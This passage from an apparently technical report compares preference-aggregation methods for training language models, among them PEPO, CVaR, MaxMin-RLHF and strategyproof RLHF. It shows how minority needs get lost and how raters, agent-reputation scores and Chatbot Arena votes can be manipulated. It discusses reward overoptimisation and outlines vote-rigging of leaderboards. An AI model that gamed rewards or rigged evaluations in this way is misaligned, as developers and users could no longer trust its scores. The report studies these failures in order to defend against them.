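Nobody can add up these weights over every possible text, but PEPO can still sample from them. One version writes a response, and the program accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest weight any version gives it divided by the writer's own weight. If the program rejects the response, it tries again. For example, a response weighted at 30% by the version that wrote it and 1% by the lowest is accepted one time in 30. Answers take longer when the versions disagree, because the program rejects more responses. In most of their experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that takes the lowest weight for each word or word fragment as the model writes.

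They also prove a guarantee that depends on how well the comparisons cover the outputs a good system would give. If the ideal response to a prompt makes up 10% of the responses in the data, the measure of coverage is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the output with the worst coverage, even one that a good system would never give. If that output makes up 0.1% of the data, the measure is 1,000, and the developer needs far more data for the same assurance.

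The proof covers only a simplified setting in which the model learns about each prompt and response separately, without using what it learned from similar ones. It also requires many more versions of the model than the researchers used. With one prompt, ten possible responses and 95% confidence, the formula gives 27 versions. In practice, two or three worked best, and with the two smaller models, adding more made the results worse because each version had less data to learn from.

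In the experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, PEPO reached a win rate of 76.1% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while two other methods for preventing overoptimisation reached 70.7% and 69.7%. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, PEPO reached 87.2% and the others 82.8% and 72.4%. Both of the other methods assume that the developer knows how the responses in the data were produced, which was not true here because they came from many different models. Neither method averages over the same three versions, so the results do not separate the effect of taking the minimum from the effect of using an ensemble.

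### Caution about outputs with few comparisons

UA-PbRL, the CVaR method of Xu and colleagues, deals with errors caused by too little data. It treats each comparison as a vote and estimates the chance that an output beats an average one. In the simplest version, every output starts with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. The estimated win rate is then 83% for an output that has won all four of its comparisons and 75% for one that has won 75 out of 100, but the first estimate is much less certain. The average of the worst 10% of plausible win rates is about 53% for the first output and 67% for the second, so a cautious system ranks the second output higher.

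The researchers tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross an area where its movements became unpredictable. The table shows results for different values of α, the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. Rewards are negative because they mostly measure the distance left to the goal.

| α | Average reward | Average reward in the worst 10% of runs | Steps in the risky area |
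|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (risk-neutral) | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| 20% | −1,993 | −2,539 | 30 |
| 10% | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
| 5% | −2,084 | −2,420 | 19 |

Only the risk level changes between the rows, so comparing them directly measures the effect of caution. At 10%, the robot gave up some average reward but did much better in its worst runs. At 5%, it spent slightly less time in the risky area, but its worst runs went less well than at 10%, so too much caution can harm the outcomes it is meant to protect.

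Xu and colleagues also used real people's comparisons of simulated robots, with occasional random penalties for moving too fast or tilting too far. In one walking task, their method earned an average reward of 1,153, compared with 426 for an ordinary reward model. In a running task, the rewards were almost equal, at 551 and 553, but the robot took 49 risky steps per run with their method and 106 with the ordinary model.

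The gains for language models were smaller. The researchers trained two models on comparisons that put safety first, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the original models on 280 test prompts about harmful subjects. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, ordinary RLHF won 59.3% of these comparisons, distributional preference learning with a risk-averse rule won 62.9%, and UA-PbRL won 65.7%. With the 1.1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 53.2%, 60.7% and 61.1%. UA-PbRL's lead over distributional preference learning is about eight prompts in the first case and one in the second, which could be chance.

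The researchers had also chosen training data in which safe responses outnumbered harmful ones, so a rule that avoids rare outputs would avoid harmful ones too. It would not have done so if harmful responses had been common in the data.

### One source of truth

In the gold-model test, each response had one true score, and no group disagreed with it. The reversed labels fell on random pairs, whereas people with different needs would repeatedly disagree with the majority on particular pairs. A gold model trained on the students' pooled comparisons would score a response that omits the Pell Grant above one that mentions it, so an aggregation rule that left out the grant would get full marks. The mathematics problems have a single right answer, and the other language-model tests give each response one verdict, so they cannot measure how much caution harms a minority either.

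If a developer trained an ensemble by splitting the students' anonymous comparisons at random into three parts, as PEPO does, about 20% of the votes in each part would favour mentioning the grant. All three versions would learn to leave it out, so the developer could not detect the loss by looking for disagreement among them.

Caution about sparse data can make things worse for a small group. If few people ask about the grant, answers that mention it will appear in few comparisons. Such an answer could win every comparison, like the output that won four out of four, and still rank below a more common answer that won three quarters of its comparisons.

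## How outputs valued by a small group are lost

When the judges are people with different needs, a low or high score can be correct for the person who gave it. The worst-case rule protects minorities by letting any group block an output that everyone else wants, but it also prevents any group from getting an output accepted when everyone else would prefer no output.

### Blocking and carrying

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the judges. The table shows how much each member must gain to get an output accepted when every other judge loses one point, and how much each member must lose to block an output when every other judge gains one point.

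| Rule | Gain needed to carry | Loss needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Average | More than 4 | More than 4 |
| Ordinary reward model (Borda count, two outputs) | No gain is enough | No loss is enough |
| Worst case | No gain is enough | Any loss |
| CVaR, worst 10% | No gain is enough | Any loss |
| Soft minimum, *k* = 1 | No gain is enough | More than 1.3 |
| Soft minimum, *k* = 0.1 | More than 5.5 | More than 3.2 |
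| Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | Between 5.9 and 17.1 | More than 3.3 |

The average treats gains and losses alike. Compared with averaging, every risk-averse rule in the table makes it easier for a small group to block an output it dislikes and harder for it to get one it values through. An ordinary reward model gives the group no power to do either, so the worst-case rule at least adds a veto.

Under the soft minimum, a group that makes up a share *p* of the judges can get an output accepted only if each of the other judges loses less than −ln(1 − *p*)/*k*. With *k* at 1, that limit is 0.22 points for a group of 20% and 0.02 points for a group of 2%. If the others each lose more than that, the output is rejected however much the group gains.

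A minority can still benefit under the worst-case rule if nobody else loses. Suppose the assistant could write a general paragraph about paying for college that covers both the Pell Grant and merit scholarships. If low-income students score it +6 and the others score it +0.5, its lowest score is +0.5, so the rule ranks it above silence. The rule rejects only outputs that leave somebody worse off, but it rejects them however small the loss. If a mention of the grant irritates the other students, the rule rejects it whether they score it −0.01 or −5.

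### Two outputs with the same scores

No level of caution accepts the grant and rejects the worthless admissions service, because the two have the same score profile. Every rule gives identical profiles the same number, so each setting of α, λ or *k* accepts both outputs or rejects both. This is this report's own argument, not a published theorem.

Which mistake is worse depends on how often such profiles are sincere. Suppose the admissions service leaves every student one point worse off, whatever the raters with a stake in it say. A sincere profile is worth +1.2 on average and a captured one −1, so accepting both is better than rejecting both when more than 45% of such profiles are sincere. If the service left each student five points worse off, the threshold would be 81%.

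One objection is that captured and sincere profiles rarely match exactly. Suppose people with a stake in a product usually make up 5% of the raters. If they score it +10 and everyone else scores it −1, the average is −0.45, so even a rule that uses the average would reject it. Tuning can therefore reduce mistakes where the profiles differ, but not where they overlap, and someone who can recruit enough raters can aim for the overlap. Accepting outputs at random doesn't help either, because the grant and the service would have the same chance of being accepted.

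A rule could also look for suspicious patterns across many outputs, such as the same fifth of the raters giving +10 to everything that one company sells. To see such a pattern, the developer must know which scores came from the same people, and an anonymous profile does not record this. Telling the two cases apart therefore still takes more information than an anonymous profile contains.

Anonymous comparisons contain even less information. Suppose 20% of students prefer a mention of the grant to silence, 20% prefer a mention of the service to silence, and comparisons between the grant and the service split evenly. The same 20% might like both equally, while the other 80% dislike both equally. Or 20% might like only the grant and a different 20% only the service, while the other 60% dislike both equally. If students choose at random when they have no preference, both populations produce these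 results. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can fit the same anonymous data.

They respond by training several reward models so that the share preferring each response matches the share of raters who prefer it. A fifth of the models, by weight, would then favour mentioning the grant. If the developer trained one assistant for each reward model and picked among them in proportion to the models' weights, about a fifth of answers would mention it, although not necessarily the answers to low-income students. The shares also only have to match on average. Leaving out the 20% entirely adds a squared error of 0.04 on that pair of responses, but only 0.0004 to the overall average if one pair in 100 is like it. The researchers also prove that developers can remove the models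 that disagree most with the population while losing only a limited amount of accuracy. That would keep out extreme views, but it could also remove the views of a small group that differs from the rest on most questions.

Outside information can help a great deal even when it is imperfect. Suppose a fact-checker approves 90% of the sound outputs with this profile and 10% of the worthless ones. In the first calculation, where the service costs each student one point, accepting whatever the checker approves is worthwhile if at least 8.5% of the profiles are sincere, compared with 45% without the checker. Knowing the raters' incomes could help in a similar way, as long as people with a stake in the service could not pose as low-income students.

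### The choice of zero

The worst-case result for the grant depends on scoring its omission as zero for everyone. The example from Siththaranjan and colleagues can just as well give low-income students a lower starting score, because without the information they may not learn how to afford college. The second pair of rows in the table scores them at −10 if the grant is not mentioned and at zero if it is.

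| Zero point | Output | Low-income students (20%) | Other students (80%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence is zero for everyone | Mention the grant | +10 | −1 | +1.2 | −1 |
| | Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-income students start at −10 | Mention the grant | 0 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| | Say nothing | −10 | 0 | −2 | −10 |

In both versions, a mention is worth ten points more than silence to low-income students and one point less to the others, so every student would make the same choices. The average is also 1.2 points higher for the mention in both. But the worst-case rule now selects the mention, because its lowest score is −1, compared with −10 for silence. This switch happens once low-income students start more than one point below the others. CVaR over the worst 10% switches to the mention in the same way.

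Comparisons cannot show which version is right, because Bradley-Terry data do not fix the zero point of anyone's reward scale. If a developer trains a separate reward model for each group, the lowest score across groups depends on the models' arbitrary zero points.

If silence is scored as zero for every group, the worst-case rule rejects any output that makes a group worse off than saying nothing, which gives every group a veto. If zero is instead a shared level of welfare, the rule gives priority to whoever is worst off, which is closer to what Rawls had in mind. The developer can also get the second version without any information about welfare, by measuring each group's scores from that group's favourite output. The scores then represent how much each group loses by not getting its first choice.

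A technical convention can have the same effect. If a developer used Eisenstein and colleagues' method and made each group's two scores add up to zero, the low-income group's scores would become +5 for mentioning the grant and −5 for silence, and the others' would become −0.5 and +0.5. The assistant would mention the grant because the lowest score for doing so, −0.5, is higher than the lowest score for silence, −5.

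With either convention, the group with the largest stake decides between two outputs, however small that group is. This keeps the grant, but it also keeps the admissions service, whose backers also report a stake of 10 points. One rater in a thousand could get an output chosen by claiming a large enough benefit. Setting the zero from household income data could separate the two cases, because the service's backers need not be poor, but that data comes from outside the score profile.

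### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), an early method for language models, uses the lowest score to help minorities rather than to give everyone a veto. It first sorts the raters into groups. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, trains each reward model on its own group's comparisons, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer must choose the number of groups and know which comparisons came from the same person, but needs no other information about the raters.

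The second stage trains the language model. At each step, the program calculates every group's average reward, finds the group with the lowest, and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward. In symbols, leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

where π is the language model, *g* is a group, and the average covers prompts *x* and the responses *y* that the model gives to them.

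The choice of zero helps explain how this can benefit a minority. If the minority's reward is lowest when the system ignores its preferences, as in the second version of the grant example, taking the minimum selects the grant it would otherwise have blocked. The comparisons alone do not determine which group has the lowest reward.

The method also averages each group's reward over many prompts before taking the minimum, so a gain on one question can offset a group's loss on another. For example, in response to a second question, a paragraph on college savings accounts might be worth +3 to high-income students and −1 to low-income ones, with silence still worth zero. A worst-case rule applied to each output would reject both this paragraph and the earlier one. Including both gives low-income students an average of +4.5 and high-income students an average of +1. The lower average is above zero,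 so the system-level rule accepts the pair.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. They simulated a majority of 80% that preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% that preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences hardly conflicted, because the majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority to tone. A short, positive review therefore satisfied both groups, whereas no output in the grant example can do so.

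In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated raters with different tastes. The researchers trained one reward model on the choices of two groups, mixed in various proportions. With equal numbers, the model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices. This fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42.0%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

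A developer could easily miss this decline. The test data contained the two groups in equal numbers, so overall accuracy fell from 68.6% to 56.8%. If the test data had matched the ten-to-one mix of the training data, overall accuracy would have been 68.9%, slightly higher than before.

The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter language model, Tulu 2, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates for three pairs of simulated groups. The second group in each pair is the minority in the ten-to-one data.

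| Pair | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1 | Second | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 | First | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2 | Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | First | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3 | Second | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one baseline without lowering the majority's. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe the raters behind their group reward models as evenly split, so the equal-groups baseline is the closer comparison. Over that baseline, the second group gained 8, 2 and 3 points, where two points equal one prompt out of 50.

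Neither baseline averages the two group reward models. Training a separate model for each group already captures the minority's preferences, so averaging the models might have produced much of the same gain. The experiments therefore show that learning each group's preferences helps, but not how much of the improvement came from taking the minimum.

### When the group is also rare in the data

A group that is small among users is often small among raters too. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF loses much of its benefit when a group has few raters, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. The likely error in a reward model's scores shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has a margin of error about ten times wider than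 if it learned from all of them. When that minority has the lowest reward, MaxMin-RLHF trains the language model on the least reliable reward model.

SharedRep-RLHF adds a shared layer that learns a small number of traits from all the groups' comparisons. For each group, the method then learns only how much weight to give each trait. A minority that wants correct answers, as everyone else does, can therefore benefit from what the method learns about correctness from the majority's comparisons.

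Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. In the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% weight to a positive tone and 30% to brevity. In the mathematics problems, both groups gave 20% weight to a correct answer, but the majority put the other 80% on brevity and the minority put it on detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score, where higher is better. The last row shows the result when the program is given each group's true scores instead of learning them.

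| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True scores known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On reviews, sharing helped at every level, and most when the minority was rarest. On mathematics, it helped up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. One possible reason is that shared traits hinder learning once a group has enough data to learn its own preferences. However, MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with 1% of the data than with 5% or 10%, so the amount of data cannot be the only cause.

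In both tests, the minority shared a criterion with the majority. But information about the Pell Grant matters to low-income students for a reason other students do not share, so the majority's comparisons would reveal little about how much they value it. The students who need this information would still have to supply most of the evidence.

The choice of zero is also a problem for the paper's theory. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal system would spread its answers most evenly over the possible responses. Adding a constant to a group's scores does not change that spread, but it can change which group has the lowest score. The most even spread and the lowest score can therefore identify the same group only under some convention about each group's zero. In the grant example, the high-income students have only a mild preference, so their spread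 is more even and this test would treat them as the worst-off group.

### When the system knows the group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the problem of zeros by comparing the groups' training penalties instead of their rewards. A group's penalty is high when the language model predicts that group's choices badly, wherever the group's zero lies. The method, a variant of DPO, tries to minimize the highest group penalty.

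The method does this by giving more weight to groups with high penalties. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their average penalties stay at 0.9 and 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the first group has 92% of the weight after ten rounds. In practice, its penalty would fall as it gained weight in training, and the weights would shift back. The method also corrects for group size, so having few comparisons does not reduce a group's influence.

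However, Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to each prompt. The assistant can then mention the grant to low-income students and leave it out for everyone else, so one output no longer has to serve every group. They prove that, if the model is flexible enough, the best system for the worst-off group is also the best system under ordinary training. Any advantage from training for the worst-off group must therefore come from the limits of real models and data, which can make some groups harder to learn.

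The method was tested with Google's Gemma 2B on survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five training runs, it predicted the worst-off country's preferred answers better than the ordinary method did and narrowed the gap between countries. But the training data always treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so protecting the worst-off country did not protect minorities within it. If 20% of Nigerians held a different view, the method would still learn to predict the majority's answer for them.

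In simulations with two artificial groups, the method usually lowered both the highest penalty for mispredicting a group's comparisons and the largest loss of reward from choosing the wrong action. In some settings, though, one version lowered that penalty but chose worse actions for the worst-off group than ordinary training did.

Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst-off group can reduce average performance, although they give no figure for the size of the loss. They suggest a compromise that puts a weight χ on the worst case and 1 − χ on the average. Applied to the original scores in the grant example, it gives

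$$(1-\chi)\times 1.2 + \chi\times(-1) = 1.2 - 2.2\chi$$

so the assistant mentions the grant as long as χ is below about 55%. This matches the earlier calculation for the admissions service, where accepting both outputs was worthwhile if more than 45% of such profiles were sincere. Here, χ acts as the probability that the high scores are worthless and the output costs every student a point. Ramesh and colleagues leave the question of how to set it to future work.

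## Which raters can manipulate which rule

The aggregation rule partly determines how many high scores are false, because people who want to change a verdict will lie in whichever way the rule makes most effective. Under averaging, exaggerated praise and exaggerated complaints have equal effect. Risk-averse rules remove most of the effect of exaggerated praise and increase the effect of exaggerated complaints, so they make promotion harder and suppression easier.

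### Counting the judges

Suppose ten judges score an output, and scores have no upper or lower limit. The table shows how many judges someone must control to push the combined score as high or as low as they like, whatever scores the other judges give.

| Rule | Judges needed to push it up | Judges needed to push it down |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 10 | 1 |
| Soft minimum | 10 | 1 |
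| Variance penalty | 10 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 9 | 1 |
| Second-lowest score | 9 | 2 |
| Fifth-lowest score | 6 | 5 |

With 11 judges, two can lower the second-lowest score without limit, but raising it without limit takes ten. In general, it takes *m* judges to lower the *m*-th lowest score this way and 12 − *m* to raise it. The two counts always add up to 12, so any added protection against suppression reduces protection against promotion by the same amount. With 1,000 judges, the 0.01 quantile is the tenth-lowest score, so ten judges can lower an output's score without limit, but raising it without limit takes 991.

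CVaR over the worst 20% averages the two lowest scores, so one rater can lower the result as far as they want by giving a falsely low score.

Under the variance penalty, a judge can lower an output's aggregate score by rating it far above the other judges. If nine judges give an output 5 and λ is 0.5, the aggregate score is 5 when the tenth judge also gives it 5, but −11 when the tenth gives it 25.

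Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move a result arbitrarily far. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) give it as about 50% for the median but zero for the mean, which a single false rating can move arbitrarily far however many honest ratings there are. The breakdown point reflects only the easier direction of manipulation, so it is also zero for the worst-case rule, even though promoting an output under that rule requires corrupting every judge.

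Limits on the scale help the average most. If scores run from 0 to 10, driving the average to either end takes all ten judges, while the number of judges needed to manipulate the worst case, the second-lowest score or the fifth-lowest score stays the same. Smaller shifts in the average still take few judges, because each judge can move it by up to one point. If a system accepts outputs that score above 5, and ten judges would honestly give a bad output 3, three false tens raise its average to 5.1 and get it accepted. If they would give a good output 7, three false zeros lower its average to 4.9 and get it rejected. Under the worst-case rule, getting the bad output accepted takes all ten judges, and getting the good one rejected takes only one.

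### Averaged reputations for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a public standard, introduced in January 2026, for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on a blockchain. Almost anyone can rate an agent, and the built-in summary is a plain mean of ratings that can be practically any size. The standard's designers warn that unfiltered averages are easy to fake, and they leave better scoring to outside services. Xiong and colleagues collected about 155,000 ratings from the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

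The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single extreme rating would have brought it down to zero. A cap of 100 would prevent that, but it would not make high averages hard to reach. To lift an agent with *n* ratings and a mean of *ū* to 90, someone must add

$$\frac{n\,(90 - \bar{u})}{100 - 90}$$

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more. Most agents had only a few ratings, so the median agent needed just one, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

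Xiong and colleagues also looked for raters whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. They flagged 74% of raters on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base. Shared funding suggests, but does not prove, that one person controls several accounts. Without the flagged raters' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no ratings. Among agents that would still have some, the flagged raters' ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

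The researchers recommend limiting each rater's influence and using either a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. Changing the formula alone would not be enough, because a median fails once about half the ratings are false, and flagged raters supplied more than 90% of the ratings on two of the blockchains. The worst-case rule would still resist promotion there if even one honest rater gave a low rating, but it would also let anyone ruin an agent's reputation for less than a cent.

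### Lying about a rival

People with honest opinions can also gain by misreporting them. Suppose three raters score two outputs:

| Output | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 4 |

The worst-case rule picks Y. Rater 2 prefers X and can get it chosen by scoring Y at 0 instead of 4, which lowers Y's result below X's. Raising X's score would not work, because rater 1's score of 3 limits X's result.

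Overstating a preferred output never helps under this rule, as long as the rater's other scores are honest. Suppose Y wins when everyone is honest, and a rater makes X win by raising their score for X. This can raise X's lowest score only if that lowest score was the rater's own. Call the rater's honest scores *x* and *y*. Then

$$x = \text{lowest score of X} \le \text{lowest score of Y} \le y$$

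so the rater liked Y at least as much as X and has gained nothing. The same argument holds with any number of outputs.

Raters can manipulate averaging by either overstating or understating a score. With honest scores, averaging picks X, but rater 1 can make it pick Y by raising their score for Y from 5 to 7 or by lowering their score for X from 3 to 1.

When two outputs compete, a rater can promote one by suppressing the other. Rater 2 got X chosen without help, although raising X's own score without limit would have required all three raters. The worst-case rule therefore protects much better against promotion when an output has to beat a fixed standard. If silence always scores zero, people with a stake in the worthless admissions service cannot get the assistant to recommend it, because the other students score the recommendation −1. But if raters also score silence, one person with a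 stake in the service can give silence −10, and the recommendation wins because its lowest score is only −1.

If scores cannot go below 0 and rater 1 retaliates against rater 2's lie by scoring X at 0, both outputs have a lowest score of 0 and the rule cannot rank one above the other.

### One dishonest labeller in preference learning

The same lies work when a method infers scores from comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can expect a better result by answering dishonestly, whatever the others do. In the paper's model, each labeller's score for an output is a weighted sum of its features, and a dishonest labeller answers comparisons as if their weights were different.

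They prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group with the lowest reward, is not strategyproof. In their example, output A is worth ½ to each of two labellers, while output B is worth ¾ to the first and ⅜ to the second. With honest answers, the method picks A. If the first labeller answers as if A were worth nothing, A's lowest score drops from ½ to 0 and the method picks B. This is the same lie rater 2 tells in the three-rater example, but expressed through comparisons. It lowers the second labeller's reward from ½ to ⅜, which defeats the method's purpose of protecting whoever does worst, although it raises the average from 0.50 to 0.56.

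The other method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises average welfare with a cautious allowance for limited data. One dishonest labeller can deprive the group of nearly all the welfare it could have had. Suppose nine labellers each value output A at about a ninth of the highest value the method allows, and a tenth gets nothing from it. Output B is worth almost nothing to the tenth labeller and nothing to the others, but it has a feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller claims to care about that feature as much as the method allows, the claim narrowly outweighs the other nine labellers' combined preference for A, and the method picks B. The allowance for limited data does not help, because the example assumes unlimited data, and more comparisons would only measure the false preference more precisely.

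### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards lying, can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare when there are *k* labellers. For ten labellers, that is 10%.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. By this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule, meaning one that never rewards lying, must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a preference-learning problem in which each labeller values their favourite output at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so it must take one of these two forms.

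Both forms can do badly. If the method always follows labeller 1, it may choose an output that everyone else ranks last, even when labeller 1's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The total value is then about 1, when the second choice would have given nearly *k*. If the method can choose between only two outputs, everyone may consider both almost worthless.

Adding randomness to the rule does not improve the worst case. Under a later version of the theorem, a strategyproof lottery must be a random mixture of rules that follow one labeller and rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose *k* labellers each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. The second choice is worth nearly *k* in total and each favourite only about 1, yet the lottery almost always picks a favourite.

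These are worst cases, and both proofs allow labellers to rank the outputs in any order. A method can do better if it restricts which preferences or outputs are possible. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned voting and market rules, still lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that makes lying nearly pointless under one such restriction. It works as follows:

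1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeller's comparisons.
2. Around each fitted set, mark out the range of weights that the labeller's data make plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate system by the possible medians that are least favourable to it.
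5. Choose the system with the highest score.

The median discourages exaggeration. Suppose five labellers' weights for short answers are −3, −2, −1, +1 and +4. The average is −0.2 and the median is −1, so both favour longer answers. If the last labeller claims a weight of +100, the average rises to +19, but the median remains −1. That labeller could move the median only by reporting a weight below −1, which would make it favour longer answers more strongly.

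With exact knowledge of everyone's reported weights, the method is fully strategyproof. With limited data, an estimation error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one, so a labeller may gain a little by exaggerating. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that a labeller can gain is

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ measures how poorly the labeller's comparisons cover the systems that training might produce. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The shortfall from the best average welfare, with *k* labellers, is at most about

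$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ* measures coverage of the best system only. The first term shrinks as labellers are added, but the second grows. Doubling the number of labellers therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term the same.

The first term depends on the claim that the median of the labellers' weights approaches their average as the number of labellers grows. This is true when the weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not in the grant example, where the average is +1.2 and the median stays at −1 however many students take part. The method would leave the grant out even with unlimited data, because it ignores strong preferences that are real along with exaggerated ones.

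The guarantees also require that a system can set every feature independently. Brevity and detail, for example, break this assumption, because an answer cannot be both as short and as detailed as possible. Where the assumption holds, the best system takes each feature to one end of its range, so only the sign of each median matters. The method is then a majority vote on each feature, apart from its allowance for uncertainty.

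### Random dictatorship and votes without strengths

A random dictatorship draws one rater by lottery and does what that rater wants. No rater gains by lying, because their answer matters only if they are drawn, and then the honest answer gives them the best result. In the grant example, an assistant that draws a student for each answer would mention the grant 20% of the time. This averages 0.24 points per student, compared with 1.2 for always mentioning it and zero for never mentioning it.

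*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) places this lottery in a larger family of strategyproof rules. The paper also assumes that scores are weighted sums of features, and it considers a system that chooses between two responses at a time. Each rule in this family decides each choice separately. It counts only which response each rater prefers, not how strongly, and an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely to be chosen.

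Majority voting and vetoes both belong to this family. Suppose the assistant mentions the grant only if at least nine of ten raters vote for it. It then takes nine raters to get the grant mentioned and two to block it, the same numbers as with the second-lowest score, but no rater has a reason to lie. So a veto is not manipulable in itself. The worst-case rule gives raters a reason to exaggerate their objections because it compares how low the scores are.

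Without preference strengths, though, no rule in the family can account for how much the grant matters to low-income students. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery's welfare loss has no upper limit. The loss is greatest when a small group cares strongly about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes.

A developer doesn't have to run the lottery for each answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give every rater the same expected benefit as the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by giving each response with the right probability. Ordinary preference training comes close to this if the system's responses follow the win rates learned from the pooled comparisons and the training questions match those that users ask. This training becomes strategyproof in the limit where raters always choose the response they prefer. But strong optimisation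 destroys the proportional result, as it did when the assistant almost stopped mentioning the grant.

The researchers also tested the lottery on real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and moral dilemmas. It lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare, because strong minority preferences rarely clashed with weak majority ones in these data. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, the lottery, ordinary pooled training and the system with the highest average welfare each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. They described each response by 15 features, which might not capture a rare need such as information about the grant.

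### Rigged leaderboards

Users of Chatbot Arena, a public chatbot leaderboard later renamed LMArena, see answers from two anonymous models and vote on which is better. The leaderboard fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to all the votes, so a vote on one pair of models can change the rank of a third. Developers have a strong incentive to rank highly because the results affect publicity, funding and sales.

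Researchers have measured how far dishonest votes could move these rankings, using copies of past votes rather than the live site. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (January 2025) reported that roughly a thousand votes could promote or demote a model if the site had no defences. The researchers worked with the site's developers on protections that, by their analysis, make manipulation substantially harder. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a few hundred dishonest votes to about 1.7 million real ones could improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, rigging lifted a model by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by only one.

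The two papers count votes differently. The figure of a thousand includes only comparisons in which the promoted model appears, about 1% of the total. Min and colleagues count every comparison the manipulator takes part in, and by that measure the simpler approach needs more than 10,000 votes to move the model up one place.

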